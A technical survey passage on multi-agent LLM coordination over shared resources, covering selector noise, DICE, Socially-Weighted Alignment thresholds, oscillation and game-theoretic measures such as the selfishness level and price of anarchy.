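| Drafts per agent | A given agent has a cooperative draft | All five agents have one |
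|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 59% | 7% |
| 8 | 83% | 40% |
| 18 | 98% | 91% |

A number of drafts that seems large enough for one agent can be far too small for a group. These figures are also probably optimistic, because drafts from one model and one context tend to resemble each other. Suppose that 40% of drafts are cooperative in half of all situations and none are in the other half. The average is still 20%, but four drafts now include a cooperative one only 44% of the time, and adding more drafts cannot raise this above 50%.

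A remedy that takes less computation is an anchor, a fixed candidate that the designer adds to every list, as in Mumcu and Yilmaz's method. With "send four requests" as an anchor, all five agents always have a cooperative option, and each agent's list grows by one candidate.

The designer has to know a good action in advance, which is easy when the action is how many requests to send but hard when it is a message in a negotiation or a piece of code. An anchor can also go out of date. If a sixth agent joins the search service, four requests each will total 24, which is over the limit. An anchor shared by all agents will not help when they need to do different things, as with the two servers.

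### Overrated actions

Having a good action on the list is only useful if the selector picks it. Selectors make errors, and choosing the highest score favours candidates whose errors happen to be in their favour. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for this effect, known from auctions as the winner's curse. If N candidates are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the winner is overrated on average by

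σ × m_N,

where m_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two candidates, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. When the candidates differ in quality the effect is smaller, because part of the winner's lead is real.

Overrating is harmless if the candidates are equally good, but it leads to worse choices when the best action has a reliable score and the others have noisy ones. Suppose the anchor "send four" is worth 6 points and is scored correctly, while each of the generator's drafts is worth 5 points but gets a score with a random error of standard deviation 1. With three drafts beside the anchor, the selector wrongly picks a draft in 40% of cases, because at least one scores above 6. With seven drafts, this happens in 70% of cases. Going from three drafts to seven lowers the chance that all five agents choose the anchor from 7% to 0.2%.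 More drafts make it more likely that the list includes a good action, but also that a worse one outscores it. In a shared service, large requests may well have noisier scores, since their value depends more on what the other agents do.

Measurements also show that choosing from a larger set is harder. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found that judges of research agents were less accurate when picking one verified attempt from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than when comparing it with a single alternative. Some decline is expected because each extra alternative gives the judge another chance to choose wrongly.

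Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose large errors in the selector's scores are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance v. Then the chosen candidate is on average worse than the best of the K candidates by at most

2√(2v ln K).

With v = 1, the bound is 3.3 points for four candidates and 4.1 for eight. It grows slowly with K, and the real loss will often be much smaller.

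Averaging the scores of several judges lowers v, but only to the extent that their errors differ. For J judges with error variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of the mean is

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

If ρ is one half, ten judges still leave 55% of the variance, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. Afrin and Shihab prove that an error shared by all the judges cannot be detected from the scores alone, so a designer has to check some choices against real outcomes. Shared errors are a particular risk if the five agents use the same model as their selector, because all five may then overrate the same greedy action in the same round.

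### DICE: choosing with some randomness

The selectors described so far try to pick the best candidate every time. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, have each agent choose at random instead, with higher probabilities for options with higher scores. In the version for frozen models, the options are settings for how the model generates text, such as how much randomness it uses, how strongly it avoids repetition and whether it may call tools. A coordinator starts each round with a message of up to 70 tokens, and then:

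1. A small trained network summarises each agent's history, and a trained controller proposes settings. The software makes a short list of options around the proposal, including some anchors.
2. A trained critic estimates the value Q(u) of each option u on the list.
3. The agent picks an option with probability proportional to exp(Q(u)/α).
4. Its frozen model writes one answer with the chosen settings, and the coordinator combines the answers of all agents, for example by majority vote.

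Training moves the critic's estimates closer to the rewards the agents receive. The language models do not change, so this is another of the borderline cases from the first section.

The temperature α controls how random the choice is. When α is near zero, the agent almost always takes the option with the highest value, and at high temperatures it chooses almost evenly. The group is in a quantal response equilibrium if every agent's choice probabilities follow this rule, given how the others choose. Xie and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is unique when the lowest temperature exceeds L_c, which measures how strongly the agents' choices affect one another's payoffs. Under further smoothness conditions, a standard update rule also converges to the equilibrium, and the remaining distance shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at every step.

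A simple game illustrates the result. Two agents earn 1 each if both choose L, 0.7 each if both choose R, and nothing if they differ. At low temperatures there are three equilibria, and in one of them the agents mostly choose R. Above a temperature of about 0.26, only the equilibrium that favours L remains. The drawback is some randomness. At a temperature of 0.3, each agent chooses L 96% of the time and earns 0.92 on average. A simpler, more cautious proof guarantees a single equilibrium at 0.425, where each agent chooses L 85% of the time and earns 0.75 on average.

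A game's only equilibrium can still be a bad one. In the file-format game from the first section, JSON and CSV are equally good. Once the temperature exceeds one half, the only equilibrium is for both agents to choose at random, so they mismatch half the time. Randomness does help in the two-server example. At a temperature of 2, each agent moves with a probability of 43% and averages about four tasks, instead of the two each gets when both always move.

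Xie and colleagues tested DICE on six sets of reasoning and planning problems, using three agents with 4 billion parameters each. These are the average scores:

| Method | Single attempt | Best of several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents with fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Three agents with DICE | 79.8% | 81.2% |

DICE scored 3.3 points higher than the single model using best-of-N with the same number of tokens. Three agents with fixed settings account for 1.5 of those points, which leaves 1.8 for the learned choice of settings.

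It is unclear how much the equilibrium theory contributed to this gain. The researchers directly checked the temperature condition only in a text version of the card game Hanabi, where it held after about 20 rounds of training. Estimating L_c on the larger tests would have taken too much computation, so they tracked how far the agents' behaviour drifted during training, which does not establish that the equilibrium is unique. The agents on the reasoning and planning problems also shared one goal, unlike the five owners of the search service.

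*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) also uses an equilibrium to choose, but among answers from one model. A second model estimates how often people would prefer each answer to each of the others. The method then picks an answer at random, with probabilities set so that, by these estimates, people would prefer none of the answers to the random pick more than half the time. This is useful when preferences run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, because then no single answer is best. However, the equilibrium is between two hypothetical ways of answering the same prompt, so it guarantees nothing for agents that share a service.

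### Choosing separately or jointly

When agents choose separately, the number of candidates to score grows in proportion to the number of agents. Five agents with four drafts each have 20. A joint selector would instead pick the best combination of drafts, and n agents with N drafts each have Nⁿ combinations. For five agents, this is 1,024 combinations with four drafts each and 32,768 with eight drafts each.

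Joint choice solves the server problem because the selector can choose a combination in which one agent moves and the other stays. It also eases the coverage problem. For the search service, the selector only needs a combination that totals at most 20 requests, so one agent can send six if another sends two. A computer can check all 1,024 combinations almost instantly if a formula gives the value of each, but if a language model has to judge each one, the group needs 1,024 calls per round.

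Having more combinations also makes it more likely that one will be overrated. If the scores are equally noisy, Afrin and Shihab's bound on the loss is √n times as large for a joint choice by n agents as for a single agent's choice, because ln(Nⁿ) = n ln N. For five agents, the bound is about 2.2 times as large.

As a compromise, the agents can choose in turn, each taking the earlier choices as given. Five agents with four drafts each then need only 20 evaluations, and the second agent in the server example chooses to stay. But the group has to wait for each agent, and it can get stuck on a worse combination of actions. If both agents in the game with L and R start at R, neither gains by switching first, even though both would earn more at L.

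Choosing actions jointly is difficult when agents have different owners, for the same reasons that joint training is. The owners would have to share their agents' drafts with a common selector and agree on a single score.

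## Weighing an agent's own goal against the group's

Agents with different owners can choose separately and still take the group into account if each one includes an estimate of the group's welfare when it scores its candidate actions. In Socially-Weighted Alignment, which Mumcu and Yilmaz proposed in February 2026, the social weight λ sets the balance between this estimate and the agent's own progress. The method needs no training and no common selector. Mumcu and Yilmaz also prove a theorem about how large λ must be before agents lose the incentive to overload a shared tool.

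### The payoff

The theorem applies to a game in which n agents share a tool with capacity C. Agent i makes xᵢ requests, X is the total, and the agent's payoff is

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) × max(0, X − C).

An agent earns one point per request. Once the total exceeds the capacity C, each excess request does β points of damage, which all n agents share equally. The simulated tool is the same size as the search service, with five agents and a capacity of 20, and β is 1.6 in the main experiment. If every agent sends four requests, each earns 4 points. If every agent sends six, the ten excess requests do 3.2 points of damage to each agent, leaving it with 2.8. If one agent alone then went back to four, it would end up with only 1.44, because it would give up two points to avoid 0.64 points of damage.

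Adding up the payoffs gives the group's welfare:

W = X − β × max(0, X − C).

This is a dilemma only if β lies between 1 and n. Below 1, an excess request does less damage than good, so overloading the tool benefits the group. Above n, an agent's own share of the damage is enough to deter it. Assuming that all agents share the damage equally is a simplification. A real service that drops requests at random would drop more of the heavy users' requests, which would weaken their incentive to overload it.

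### Deriving the threshold

Each agent maximises a blend of its own payoff and the group's average payoff:

Uᵢ = (1 − λ)Rᵢ + λW/n.

When the tool is overloaded, one more request changes Rᵢ by 1 − β/n and W/n by (1 − β)/n. The blend therefore changes by

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n = [n − β − λ(n − 1)] / n.

This is zero or negative when

λ ≥ λ* = (n − β)/(n − 1).

For five agents, λ* is 0.85 if β is 1.6 and 0.5 if β is 3. Below capacity, an extra request always raises Uᵢ, so an agent above the threshold maximizes Uᵢ by filling the tool without overloading it.

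Raising λ lowers the value an agent gives to its own requests, from 1 point each at λ = 0 to 1/n at λ = 1. It does not change the weight the agent gives to the damage, because the damage term is the same in Rᵢ and W/n. An agent stops overloading the tool when the value of its own request drops to β/n, the agent's share of the damage from one excess request. In a large group that share is tiny, so λ has to be close to 1 to prevent overloading.

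The problem goes away if the agents blend in total welfare W instead of the average. Repeating the derivation with (1 − λ)Rᵢ + λW gives a threshold of

(n − β) / (β(n − 1)),

which approaches 1/β as the group grows:

| Agents | Average welfare, β = 1.6 | Average welfare, β = 3 | Total welfare, β = 1.6 | Total welfare, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
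| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Limit | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The two versions express the same preferences on different scales. In the version with total welfare, λ is the weight an agent puts on each of the other agents' payoffs when its own payoff has a weight of 1. For five agents and β = 1.6, both thresholds mean that an agent must value the others' payoffs a little over half as much as its own.

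The scale still matters if a designer sets λ once and leaves it. With average welfare, λ = 0.9 is enough for five agents but not for eight. With total welfare, λ = 0.63 is enough for a group of any size.

Within the game, setting λ = 1 has no drawback, and it removes the incentive to overload for any β above 1. Outside the game, a lower λ can be better because an owner pays for an agent to finish the owner's task, and the agent usually has much better information about its own needs than about the group's. Using the lowest λ that removes the incentive to overload keeps what the owner gives up as small as possible.

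### How an agent applies the rule

An agent cannot calculate Uᵢ when it chooses, because it does not know what the others are about to send. Mumcu and Yilmaz therefore use an estimate. In each round:

1. The agent updates a running average μ of past requests, μₜ = (1 − α)μₜ₋₁ + αx̄ₜ₋₁, where x̄ₜ₋₁ is the average request in the previous round. The smoothing rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the newest observation.
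2. The language model drafts several candidate actions.
3. Each candidate a gets an own score of a/x_max, where x_max is the largest request allowed.
4. Each candidate also gets a group score. The predicted load is a + (n − 1)μ, since the agent assumes that each of the others will send the average. The welfare formula turns this load into a predicted welfare, which the software divides by C. Negative results become zero.
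5. The agent carries out the candidate with the highest value of (1 − λ) × own score + λ × group score.

An agent needs to know only the average request, not who sent what. Suppose that μ is 4, β is 1.6 and x_max is 10, and the model has drafted three candidates:

| Candidate | Own score | Group score | Blend at λ = 0.5 | Blend at λ = 0.8 | Blend at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send 3 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.820 | 0.885 |
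| Send 4 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | **0.880** | **0.940** |
| Send 8 | 0.80 | 0.88 | **0.840** | 0.864 | 0.872 |

At λ = 0.5 the agent sends eight requests, because 0.840 is the highest blend in that column. At the two higher weights it sends four.

### The experiment

Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the method on five models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Five copies of a model shared the tool in episodes of 20 steps, and the researchers raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the average welfare and the overload rate, which is the share of steps with more than 20 requests.

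With β at 1.6, all five groups overloaded the tool at low λ and became stable only when λ was high. Some models stayed near the maximum overload rate until λ was close to 0.85, while others improved gradually over the middle of the range. Welfare rose most over the λ values where overload fell, so the agents were not avoiding overload simply by leaving the tool idle.

The researchers then ran Phi-3.5-mini with β at 3, which should lower the λ threshold from 0.85 to 0.5. The group persistently overloaded the tool when λ was below 0.5 and was consistently safe at 0.5 and above. Overload also did more harm in this version, so the agents lost more welfare when λ was too low.

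This is good evidence that the rule can stabilise a group, but little evidence about whether language models care about one another, because a formula makes every choice and the model only supplies the options. For the same reason, the age and size of the models matter less here than in the experiments with prompts. If a newer model drafted similar options, the formula would make the same choices.

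Mumcu and Yilmaz attribute the differences between models to their limited lists of candidates and to randomness in their drafts. That explains why some groups overload the tool more than others, but not why overload would fall gradually as λ rises. When λ is below the threshold, a larger request always has a higher score, so an agent picks its largest candidate whether λ is 0.2 or 0.6. A gradual decline must have another cause, such as drafts that change with λ or chance differences between episodes.

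### The threshold in the software

The scores in step 3 and step 4 do not add up to the utility in the theorem. The own score leaves out the agent's share of the damage, and the two scores have different scales. As a result, the procedure has its own threshold, which Mumcu and Yilmaz do not calculate. When the predicted load is above capacity, one more request adds 1/x_max to the own score and takes (β − 1)/C from the group score. The agent has no reason to ask for more when

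(1 − λ)/x_max ≤ λ(β − 1)/C,

or

λ ≥ C / (C + (β − 1)x_max).

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. The paper does not state x_max, but if it is 10, the threshold is 0.77 for β = 1.6 and 0.5 for β = 3. In the worked example above, the procedure chooses four requests at λ = 0.8, but the utility in the theorem is higher for eight (4.16 against 4.00), because 0.8 is below 0.85.

The two thresholds agree only if x_max equals C/(n − β), which is 5.9 for β = 1.6 and 10 for β = 3, so no single value of x_max makes them agree in both experiments. The match at β = 3 would therefore be a coincidence of the chosen numbers. At λ = 0.5, an agent with x_max = 10 would be indifferent between filling the tool and overloading it. The clean result at λ = 0.5 suggests that x_max was somewhat larger or that ties went to the smaller request.

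The published results can't show which threshold applied. With β = 1.6, the theorem predicts that λ = 0.9 is the first stable value tested, while the procedure with x_max = 10 predicts 0.8. These values are one step apart on a coarse grid, so the difference is easy to miss, particularly when some models improve gradually. Changing the number of agents would be a much better test, because with ten agents and the same capacity, the theorem's threshold rises to 0.93 while the procedure's stays at 0.77. Mumcu and Yilmaz varied β but always used five agents.

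The procedure's formula is arguably the more convenient one for a designer, since λ does not need to change when agents join. But the designer has to treat x_max as part of the incentive. If the owner of the service raises the largest allowed request from 10 to 20, the own score of every candidate halves, and the threshold for β = 1.6 falls from 0.77 to 0.63. If the owner lowers it to 5, the threshold rises to 0.87, and a group with λ = 0.8 starts trying to overload the tool.

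### When the group score reaches zero

Setting negative group scores to zero creates a further problem. Predicted welfare falls to zero when the load reaches βC/(β − 1). For β = 1.6 this is about 53 requests, which is more than the 50 that five agents with a limit of ten each can send. For β = 3 it is 30, which they can exceed.

Suppose β is 3 and agents have recently averaged eight requests each. Each agent then expects 32 requests from the other four. Even if it sends none, the predicted load is above 30, so every candidate has a group score of zero. Only the agent's own score distinguishes the candidates, so each agent sends as many requests as it can. The average rises, and the same thing happens in the next round. Raising λ does not help unless it is exactly 1, in which case all candidates tie.

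Agents can fall into this trap at a lower average. If requests have averaged six and λ is 0.6, sending nothing has a blended score of 0.36 and sending ten has 0.40. Without the cut at zero, sending ten would score only 0.16, so the agent would hold back.

The agents stop taking an overload into account sooner when it is worse for the group. In the experiment with β = 3, the group was stable from λ = 0.5, so it presumably started from a low enough average, which the paper also doesn't report. The software can easily fix the problem by keeping the negative scores or rescaling them so that zero stands for the worst possible load.

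### Everyone filling the same gap

Above the threshold, no agent wants to overload the tool. The group may still do so, because all the agents choose at the same time. If suitable candidates are available, each agent sends the number of requests that fills the capacity it expects to be free, C − (n − 1)μ. When all of them do this, the next running average is

(1 − α)μ + α[C − (n − 1)μ] = (1 − αn)μ + αC.

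The average stays put when μ = C/n, which is four requests per agent for the search service. In every round, the distance from this value is multiplied by 1 − αn. It shrinks only if

α < 2/n,

or 0.4 for five agents. Here is what happens if the average starts at 2 and no agent can send more than ten:

| Round | Each sends, α = 0.5 | Total | Each sends, α = 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
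| 2 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 28 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | 9 | 45 | 4 | 20 |

The group settles in the third round with α = 0.2, but with α = 0.5 it never settles and ends up alternating between about 43 requests and none. With β = 1.6, the alternating group's welfare averages about 3 points per round, compared with 20 for a group that settles and 2 for selfish agents that always send ten requests. The alternation therefore removes almost all the benefit of a high λ, even though every agent follows the theorem.

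The result is even worse with β = 3 and λ = 0.6. The average reaches six after the first round, and the cut at zero makes each agent send ten requests in the second round instead of none. The group then stays at 50 requests permanently.

The paper does not state α either. The low overload rates at high λ suggest that α was small enough to prevent large swings, or that the models' drafts were too similar from round to round to produce them. A designer who copies the method cannot rely on this, since an α of 0.2 works for five agents but fails with ten or more.

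Economists know this problem from Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. According to *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies* (2024), Palander found that three firms responding to one another simultaneously can oscillate endlessly, and that with more than three the process fails to converge. Fisher later showed that the outcome depends heavily on how fast firms adjust. Agents sharing a tool oscillate more easily than firms in a standard Cournot market, because an agent filling free capacity cuts its requests by one for each extra request from the others, while a Cournot firm facing a linear price cuts its output by only half a unit for each extra unit from its rivals. Two agents that respond only to the last round are enough to keep the tool's load oscillating.

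### Evidence from current models

Language models make the same mistake without a formula. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which 16 agents each had one job to run on either of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two, so the group could have finished in two rounds. When GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received, all 16 chose A. The ten whose jobs A rejected then all moved to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting all moved back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

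Agents sometimes need information, so hiding it is not a general solution. In another part of the study, server A had failed and recovered, but the status report was out of date. Groups of Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 74% of their deadlines without the request counts and 20% with them, because the counts showed that A was working again. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) found that, across six games, sharing more information tended to raise welfare in those where the agents' habits already served the group and to lower it in the others. In congestion games, the added information made agents crowd in together and stay away together.

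Ezaki and colleagues found a way to keep the information and reduce the crowding. They gave nine agents proof that A had recovered, at a point when the two servers could complete eight jobs between them. If all nine chose A, only six jobs would finish. The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. These are the average numbers of completed jobs:

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
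|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

The last two columns used the same set of prompts, distributed differently among the groups, so the gain came from giving members of the same group different inputs. If nine agents each independently chose A with the best single probability, 74%, they would complete 7.40 jobs on average, so the two models came close to what independent choice can achieve. However, Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A regardless of the numbers, and GPT-6 Luna changed only four of 216 choices.

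In Socially-Weighted Alignment, a formula determines the choice, so the designer can build in differences between the agents. For example, agents could use their numbers to decide who revises its request in which round. If only one agent changes its request at a time, it fills the free capacity exactly, because no other agent is trying to fill the same gap. But with five agents, each can respond only every fifth round.

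When a language model, rather than a formula, responds to the reported load, the way the report is written also matters. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read where the others were and decided whether to move forward, stay or move back. At the stronger of two settings for the agents' influence on one another, every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. Claude agents did the reverse. The task had no capacity to exceed, but the result suggests that changing the report's format could make a steady group oscillate.

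### Unequal splits

Suppose a group has settled at exactly 20 requests with λ above the threshold. No agent gains by sending more, because that would overload the tool, or by sending fewer, because an extra request below capacity is always worth sending. This is true however the requests are divided, so every split that totals 20 is a Nash equilibrium under the blended utility. For example, all five agents could send four requests each, or two could send ten each and the other three none.

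With λ = 0.9 and β = 1.6, an agent that receives nothing could raise its own payoff by 0.68 with a single request, but average welfare would fall by 0.12. The blend gives 0.1 × 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.12 = −0.04, so the agent still sends no request. Total welfare is 20 in both splits, which illustrates the objection from Xu and colleagues in the first section that a sum doesn't show who gets what.

The procedure happens to avoid this outcome because its forecast is crude. Each agent assumes that every other agent will send the average of four requests, even when two of them are sending ten. It therefore expects room for four requests, whatever it sent last time. If all agents have the same candidates, they go from a split of 10, 10, 0, 0 and 0 to sending four each in the next round.

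Having each agent subtract its own requests from the total would improve this forecast, but it would also make an unequal split permanent. A heavy user would see ten requests from the others and keep sending ten, while an agent that had sent none would see 20 and keep sending none. The designer can prevent this by capping each agent's requests at its fair share, although an idle agent's share then goes unused.

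*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reports lasting inequality in experiments where three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to request one unit of a limited resource, without a selector or any messages. About a quarter of the 154 agents across the experiments asked rarely, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. Three agents got none in a whole 100-round experiment. Nearly half of the agents asked in 85% of rounds and also often got nothing, because they kept overloading the resource together.

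With four agents sharing two units of a resource, groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger models in 72.5%. Four agents that each tossed a coin would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. The comparison between small and large models is weak because the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities in the agents' prompts. Those personalities also contributed to the inequality between agents. An agent told to be cautious was especially likely to end up with little, so owners who ask their agents for restraint may be giving their share to others.

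### A social weight that changes during play

In Socially-Weighted Alignment, the designer sets a fixed λ. Agents that aren't given a λ seem to change how much they weigh others' interests over time. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) estimated this weight from the choices of Gemini Pro agents in a repeated Cournot game with two firms. A firm that produces x₁ while its rival produces x₂ earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). Selfish firms end up producing 5 each, but their combined profit is highest when each produces 3.75.

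Let θ be the weight a firm puts on its rival's profit when its own counts as 1. This is the same scale as λ in the version with total welfare. A firm that maximises its own profit plus θ times its rival's will choose x₁ so that

θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂.

Both agents started with an output of 5, which means a θ of 0. In the second round one of them dropped to 4 while the other stayed at 5, which gives the first agent a θ of 0.4. The second agent followed, and by the fifth round both were at 3.75 with a θ of 1. The researchers then made the rival overproduce. The other agent's θ immediately fell to 0, and it raised its output as a punishment. When the rival cut back sharply in the next round, the agent returned to 3.75. Concern for the other fell again near the end of the game, with θ at 0.6 in the second-to-last round and 0 in the last.

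These estimates come from a few short games, and a θ calculated from a single choice at best describes that choice. The paper's example of a cooperative prompt also tells agents to match low bids and punish exploitation, so some of the pattern may reflect those instructions.

With a fixed λ, an agent doesn't abandon restraint in the last round, and one bad round doesn't set off a series of reprisals. In the search service with β = 1.6, an agent must give the others a weight of at least 0.53 to hold back, so if that weight dropped from 1 to 0, the agent would go straight to its maximum request. But an agent with a fixed λ does nothing to discourage a partner from exploiting it.

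Yao and colleagues report that in groups of more than two, agents cooperated when they could see one another's actions. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically and did not approach the best joint result, although the total contains everything that affects their payoffs. The five agents at the search service also see only a total. A formula can use that total, which is an argument for letting it make the final choice instead of the model.

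### Limits of the method

Mumcu and Yilmaz name the estimate of the group's welfare as a key limitation. If the estimate is noisy or late, λ may be less stabilising, and they suggest that future versions allow for uncertainty or use cautious estimates. They also note that load is much harder to measure in a debate or a piece of creative writing than in a queue of requests.

They nevertheless propose several wider uses. In a team of coding agents, the shared resource could be the number of changes that a code repository and its tests can absorb before agents spend their time repairing one another's work. For agents that share a conversation history, it could be the amount of text the model can read, since long messages push out earlier instructions. The general rule should carry over, but the threshold will be hard to calculate because nobody knows β for a merge conflict, and a guess can easily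 be wrong. A designer who assumes β = 3 for five agents and sets λ at 0.6 will see persistent overload if the true value is 1.6. Setting λ high is safer than trying to match the threshold exactly.

The theorem also assumes identical agents. Real teams have members with different roles, such as a manager and a programmer, and Mumcu and Yilmaz expect the single threshold to become a set of conditions on the agents' separate weights. They suggest giving more social responsibility to agents that can do more harm, such as those that can write to a database. Under the payoff formula, however, a more harmful agent needs a lower weight to hold back, because it bears a share of the damage itself. If its excess requests do 3 points of damage each and everyone else's do 1.6, it needs a λ of only 0.5, while the others need 0.85. A higher weight may still be sensible as a safety margin, since its mistakes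 do more damage.

In either case, an agent's incentive depends on its own λ, not on the other agents'. An agent whose owner leaves λ at zero will ask for as much as it can, however much the others hold back.

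## When concern for the group helps, and when only some agents have it

Researchers have been studying agents that weigh the group's welfare against their own since at least the 1990s, long before Socially-Weighted Alignment. Their results cover many games besides sharing one tool, and in some of these games, more concern for the group makes worse outcomes stable. When agents share one tool, concern for the group does help, but each owner does best if only the other owners' agents have it.

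### The selfishness level

How much must agents care about the group before they will stick to the best outcome? Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, answer this by adding a share of welfare to each agent's payoff. If pᵢ is the payoff of agent i and W is welfare, the agent maximises

pᵢ + αW.

The selfishness level is the smallest non-negative α at which some outcome that maximises W is also a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If no such α exists, the level is infinite.

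To calculate the selfishness level, we start from a best outcome and look at every change that would benefit the agent making it. Apt and Schäfer call the agent's gain divided by the group's loss the appeal factor of the change. An agent resists a change if α is at least as large as its appeal factor, so α must equal or exceed the largest appeal factor. If there are several best outcomes, the selfishness level is the smallest α that any of them needs. In the search-service dilemma from the first section, an agent that stops holding back gains 1 point while the total falls from 6 to 4, so the appeal factor and the selfishness level are both ½.

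Take the public goods game described earlier, with n agents and a multiplier of c instead of 1.6. An agent that keeps back one token gains 1 − c/n, while the group loses c − 1. For c between 1 and n, the selfishness level is therefore

(1 − c/n) / (c − 1).

The shared tool has the same structure, with β in place of c. Once the tool is full, an extra request increases its sender's payoff by 1 − β/n and reduces the group's total by β − 1. For five agents and β = 1.6, the level is (1 − β/n)/(β − 1) = 0.68/0.6, or about 1.133.

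The social weight λ measures the same thing on another scale. Dividing the blend (1 − λ)Rᵢ + λW/n by 1 − λ doesn't change which action is best, and it shows that

α = λ / (n(1 − λ)).

At λ = 0.85, this equals 0.85/(5 × 0.15), or 1.133 again. So the threshold that Mumcu and Yilmaz derived for the shared tool is the selfishness level of a public goods game, expressed in different units. For the earlier experiment, with seven agents and a multiplier of 1.6, the same formulas give λ = 0.9.

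In a public goods game, larger groups need more concern because the return on each token is split among more agents. Larger groups need less concern when each act of cooperation benefits every other agent in full, as when a coding agent fixes a bug in a library that all the others use. If helping costs the helper c and gives each of the others b, the selfishness level is c/(b(n − 1) − c). With b = 2 and c = 1, this level is 1 for two agents but only 1/7 for five, and the corresponding λ falls from 0.67 to 0.42. A designer who adds agents to a group therefore needs to know whether the benefit is split among them or goes to each in full before changing λ.

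### When damage builds up gradually

A finite weight is enough at the shared tool because the damage starts abruptly at capacity, but many real services slow down gradually as load rises. Apt and Schäfer analyse a simple version of the gradual case, in which each agent takes a share sᵢ of a resource and receives sᵢ(1 − S), where S is the total taken, or nothing if S is above 1. Welfare is S(1 − S), which is highest when the agents together take half of the resource.

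Suppose five agents take 0.1 each and one of them considers taking d more. It would gain d(0.4 − d), and the group would lose d². The gain is three times the loss when d = 0.1 and 39 times when d = 0.01, and the ratio keeps growing as d shrinks. No finite α can deter every small increase, so the selfishness level is infinite. Apt and Schäfer prove the same for Cournot competition.

They read this as meaning that no amount of shared welfare will lead the agents to a best outcome. That is correct, but the agents can come very close to one. These are the equilibria for five agents when each takes the same positive share:

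| λ | Total taken | Welfare, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 56% |
| 0.85 | 0.62 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 99% |

An infinite selfishness level is therefore no reason to give up on λ if a small loss is acceptable.

The same game has a far worse equilibrium, in which all five agents try to take the whole resource and nobody gets anything. If only one agent changes its action, its own payoff and the group's stay at zero, so even an agent with λ = 1 has no reason to take less. The selfishness level does not reflect this danger because it depends only on whether *some* equilibrium is a best outcome.

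### The price of anarchy

A measure of the worst case is the price of anarchy. For games about costs,

price of anarchy = total cost in the worst equilibrium / lowest possible total cost.

For games about payoffs, the price of anarchy is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium. A value of 1 means that every equilibrium is as good as possible. Five selfish agents at the shared tool end up with a welfare of 2 when the best possible is 20, so the price of anarchy is 10. It is 1 when λ is above 0.85 for all five agents.

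In other settings, concern for the group can raise the price of anarchy. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example, in which an agent minimises (1 − α) times its own cost plus α times the group's total cost. α runs from 0 to 1 and corresponds to λ in the version with total welfare.

Suppose five agents need a data service and can choose one priced at 1 or one priced at 10. The users of a service split its price equally. All five currently use the expensive one and pay 2 each. An agent that switches alone will pay 1 instead of 2, but the other four still need the old service, so the group's bill rises from 10 to 11. At α = ½, the agent's saving and the group's loss cancel out, so it has no reason to switch. If the expensive service cost 9, the agent would strictly prefer to stay. Selfish agents, by contrast, would switch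 one after another until the group paid only 1. For n agents, the price of anarchy is n/(1 − α), so with five agents it rises from 5 at α = 0 to 50 at α = 0.9.

The effect is milder in linear congestion games, where each agent uses a set of services and the delay at each service rises in a straight line with the number of users. The price of anarchy in these games is

(5 + 4α) / (2 + α),

which rises from 2.5 for selfish agents to 3 for fully altruistic ones. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, confirm with an example that the formula is exact. At α = 1, the example has three agents, three slow services, where each user waits two minutes per user, and three fast ones, where each waits one minute per user. (The minutes are added here for illustration.) Every agent has a direct route through one slow and one fast service, and a detour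 through two slow services and one fast one. These are the waiting times:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the direct route | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| All take the detour | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
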